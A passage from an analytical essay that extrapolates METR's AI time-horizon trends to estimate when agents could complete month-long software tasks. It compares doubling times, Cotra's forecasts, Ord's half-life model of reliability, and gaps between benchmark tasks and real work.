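Much of that widening must come from the scenario. The gap tripled in four months while OpenAI's horizon also grew, so the forecast horizon must have more than tripled, which means a doubling time of under two and a half months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows only 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap with METR's trend would have only slightly more than doubled even if OpenAI's horizon had not grown. Four months is also too short to measure a growth rate well, especially if employees gave the agents harder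 work as the agents improved. A year of slow growth on a fixed mix of tasks would be much stronger evidence that METR's doubling time does not apply to real research.

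## Forecasts of month-long tasks, from March 2025 to November 2026

METR has extrapolated its trend to month-long tasks since its first paper. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours as the target for two reasons. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most experts who have a month to work would surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to learn the job and become useful, so an AI with that horizon might pick up context the way an employee does.

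| Published | Trend extrapolated | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Late 2029 |
| Later in 2025 | 2019 to o3 | Mid-2029 (80% interval: mid-2028 to mid-2030) |
| Later in 2025 | 2024 and 2025 only | As early as the start of 2027 |
| November 2026 | METR's latest, with the TH2 tasks | June 2027 |

The second row comes from the paper's discussion section; the introduction gives mid-2031 as the end of the range. The last row is adjusted from Kinniment and colleagues' projection of a 200-hour horizon in July 2027. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours about four weeks earlier.

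METR's central forecast is therefore now two years earlier than it was, and a year before the original 80% interval begins. That interval allowed for noise around the six-year trend but not for the possibility that a faster trend had replaced it. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a date from the faster trend, which is much closer to METR's current forecast, but they gave it little weight at the time because it was based on so few models.

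No one has measured a 167-hour horizon yet, so the forecasts can be checked only against progress so far. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes in that paper. From there, doubling every 207 days, the paper's long-run rate, would have led to a horizon of about 13 hours by 20 November 2026. Doubling every 143 days, the 2024–2025 rate, would have led to 31 hours. The best models' reported horizon by then was about 40 hours.

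### The formula and its results

All these extrapolations use the same formula:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the horizon reaches a month. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. A month of work is 10,020 minutes, 31 times as long, so 5.0 doublings remained. From a horizon of 40 hours, 2.1 doublings remain. The table uses the three doubling times METR published with TH1.1, followed by the centre and both ends of its November 2026 interval.

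| Starting point | Doubling time | Wait | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 minutes, November 2025 | 196 days (since 2019) | 32 months | July 2028 |
| 320 minutes, November 2025 | 131 days (since 2023) | 21 months | September 2027 |
| 320 minutes, November 2025 | 89 days (since 2024) | 15 months | February 2027 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 4.9 months | 10 months | September 2027 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months | July 2027 |
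| 40 hours, November 2026 | 2.1 months | 4 months | March 2027 |

The forecasts in the last three rows start from the date of METR's update. Starting from the release of the models that reached 40 hours would make all three dates earlier by the same amount. The 40-hour figure is only a rough reading of a news report, but it agrees with METR's projection of 200 hours in July 2027, which implies 40 to 49 hours in November 2026 at 3.6 months per doubling.

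Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 with a doubling time of 131 days gives a forecast of September 2027 for month-long tasks. If the model's horizon were half as long, the date would be one doubling time later, in January 2028. If the doubling time were 196 days instead, each of the five doublings would take 65 days longer, delaying the date by almost 11 months.

The doubling time mattered even more in March 2025, when about eight doublings remained. Now that two remain, moving the doubling time to either end of its interval shifts the forecast date by about three months, while a factor-of-two error in the 40-hour figure shifts it by 3.6 months. METR's individual horizons have usually been uncertain by at least a factor of two.

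### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and applied the long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, which gave a little under 20 hours. She then raised the figure because growth might have sped up.

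By 5 March Cotra thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, and gave more weight to the model's successes on METR's longest tasks and to agents elsewhere completing very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as a C compiler. With ten months of progress left, she no longer thought it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

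The formula shows how much of the difference between her two forecasts comes from the doubling time. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, it gives the following horizons.

| Doubling time | 20 November 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 19 hours | 22 hours |
| 131 days | 36 hours | 45 hours |
| 89 days | 89 hours | 122 hours |

Her January median is close to the first row, and her March guess is close to the last. The 40 hours reported in November is closest to the middle row, so she was probably right that her January forecast was too low, but her March guess looks too high. That may be partly because she started from too high a level. Growing from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December takes a doubling every 3.5 months, almost exactly METR's current estimate. The same growth from 7.6 hours, METR's noise-corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, leads to only 63 hours.

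However, this is weak evidence for any one doubling time. METR's latest estimates use new tasks whose lengths are mostly expert guesses. If those guesses are twice the true lengths, the true figure is 20 hours, as the six-year trend predicted.

### Combining the two intervals

A forecast needs a current horizon and a doubling time, and METR publishes an interval for each. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval is 170 to 729 minutes for the horizon and 107 to 161 days for the doubling time. Combining the ends of these intervals gives a crude range of dates. The earliest is January 2027, from the longest horizon and shortest doubling time, and the latest is June 2028, from the shortest horizon and longest doubling time.

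That range is too wide to be a 95% interval if the two errors are independent, because both would rarely be so extreme in the same direction. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Combining the errors in the logarithm of the waiting time this way gives a range of March 2027 to March 2028, a year instead of almost a year and a half.

But the errors are not independent, since METR estimates both quantities from the same results. If the suite contains long tasks that are easy for AI, the newest model's estimated horizon is too long and the trend line is too steep, and both errors make the forecast too early. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the range is about 15 months. An error that raises the older models' horizons more than the newest one's makes the current horizon too long but the trend too shallow, so the effects on the forecast partly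 cancel.

The published intervals do not include the correlation, so no formula can derive the correct spread of dates from their end points. In their sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues instead calculated a date within each bootstrap sample, using that sample's own horizons and trend line, and then looked at the spread of those dates. Reading the current level from the trend line also avoids treating one model's lucky result as the starting point for all future growth.

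### The cost of higher reliability

A 50% horizon of a month would mean that agents fail half of all month-long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and doubled at almost the same rate (every 204 days, compared with 207 for 50% horizons). A fivefold gap is about 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5). If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach a month (167 hours) more than eight months after the 50% horizon does, in about March 2028.

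The gap may now be larger. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a difference of 3.3 doublings, or a full year. Some of that difference arises because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then declines like a radioactive substance:

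p = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the task's human time and h, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. An agent that succeeds half the time on a day's work succeeds a quarter of the time on two days' work. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps in sequence, and that failing any of them ruins the whole. If the failure rate per minute halves every seven months, the horizon at every level of reliability doubles every seven months, as METR found for 50% and 80%.

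In this model, the horizon for success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5, where h is the 50% horizon. The table compares the model with METR's logistic curve, with the curve's steepness set so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. The delays assume a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Ord: times shorter than the 50% horizon | Ord: delay | Logistic: times shorter | Logistic: delay |
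|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 6 months | 5 | 8 months |
| 90% | 6.6 | 10 months | 13 | 13 months |
| 99% | 69 | 22 months | 207 | 28 months |
| 99.9% | 693 | 34 months | 3,040 | 42 months |

Ord's model predicts higher success rates than the logistic curve on short tasks, but lower rates on tasks well beyond the agent's horizon. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete 6% of month-long tasks under his model and 23% under the logistic curve.

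Ord drew his curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's curves, with one parameter instead of two. He did not compare the fits formally, and he presents the constant failure rate as a rough pattern that may not extend to other tasks. He predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be a third of its 50% horizon. The ratio was fairly close to that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a quarter, but much further off for Claude Opus 4.6, at a tenth.

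Ord anticipated one reason for such a mismatch. If some tasks carry more risk per minute than others, each can have a constant failure rate while the average success rate across tasks falls more slowly with task length than his formula predicts. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks near its horizon look like such a mixture. It is therefore doubtful that Ord's model describes the shape of METR's curves, but it could still describe what happens within a single task.

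### A bend in the trend

METR's bootstrap intervals and its 2025 sensitivity analysis account for errors in measuring the past trend, such as those due to luck in the choice of tasks, but not for the possibility that the trend changes.

There are arguments that growth will speed up and that it will slow down. Kwa and colleagues expected growth to speed up as models were trained to act as agents and, later, as AI automated AI research, but they thought limits on computing power could slow it down. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of computing spending and can no longer expand so quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the opposite. They work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, and they take METR's assessment of Anthropic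 to mean that AI is already speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

A bend in the trend shifts the forecast more when more doublings remain. For example, the next doubling might take as long as expected, but each later one might take 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

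| Doublings left | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (early 2025) | Date comes 29% sooner | 43% later |
| 5 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 18% sooner | 22% later |
| 2 (November 2026) | 5% sooner | 5% later |

A slight curve in the trend can no longer change the forecast for month-long tasks much, but it can still greatly change forecasts for longer tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so a first doubling of 3.6 months would lead to an infinite horizon within three years. In its note on limitations, METR accepts that there is a good argument for this kind of accelerating growth eventually, because an AI as general as a person could have an infinite horizon. It also warns that, in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move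 the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Whether month-long tasks are a different kind of task

The extrapolation also assumes that going from week-long to month-long tasks is as hard for AI as earlier increases of the same ratio. Nguyen and Fithian fitted the relation between human time and difficulty only up to 30 hours, and METR has few baselines for the longer tasks it has since added.

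Cotra gives a reason to expect the relation to flatten. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project splits fairly naturally into parts, and most large projects may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

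Ord's model implies the opposite. If a month-long project consists of four week-long parts and an agent has a 50% chance at each, it completes the whole project only 6% of the time. The two views differ mainly over whether agents can notice a failed part and redo it. If the agent can reliably recognise success and gets up to four independent tries at each part, its chance of completing the project rises to 77%. But if a third of all parts are ones the agent always fails, as with GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, retries cannot raise that chance above about 20%.

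Errors in the listed lengths of the new tasks could also delay the date. Suppose every length is an expert's estimate and 95% of them fall between 18 seconds and 200 hours. Under METR's model of estimation error, tasks listed at 40 hours would then typically take about 23 hours, and an agent would need a horizon of about 415 listed hours to handle tasks that actually take a month. That horizon is twice the length of METR's longest task, and at METR's doubling time agents would reach it 12 months after November 2026 instead of seven.

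METR adds that its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human projects involve other people. It has no tasks in which the agent works back and forth with a person. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can replace one who works alone. METR says there is no right answer.

### Real work

The intervals apply only to work like METR's tasks. In a follow-up, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons for computer operation lag by 19 to 24 months. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and how often a model completed it. If price is a fair proxy for working hours, as METR thinks it should be, that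 benchmark has no horizon to extrapolate.

Passing an automatic test is also easier than doing the job. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. If they rejected half of all passing work at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would have only a 50% success rate, so no agent could have a 50% horizon for acceptable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

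OpenAI's internal results suggest a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours on its own research tasks, which allows a rough forecast for one kind of real work. A one-month horizon is 6.2 doublings longer. It would arrive in October 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in March 2030 at the six-year average of 6.4 months. Both dates fall within the 80% interval that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. If OpenAI counts the hours of researchers who already know the code, the dates would have to be earlier to be comparable with METR's. If Naam is right that horizons are growing more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, October 2028 is too early.
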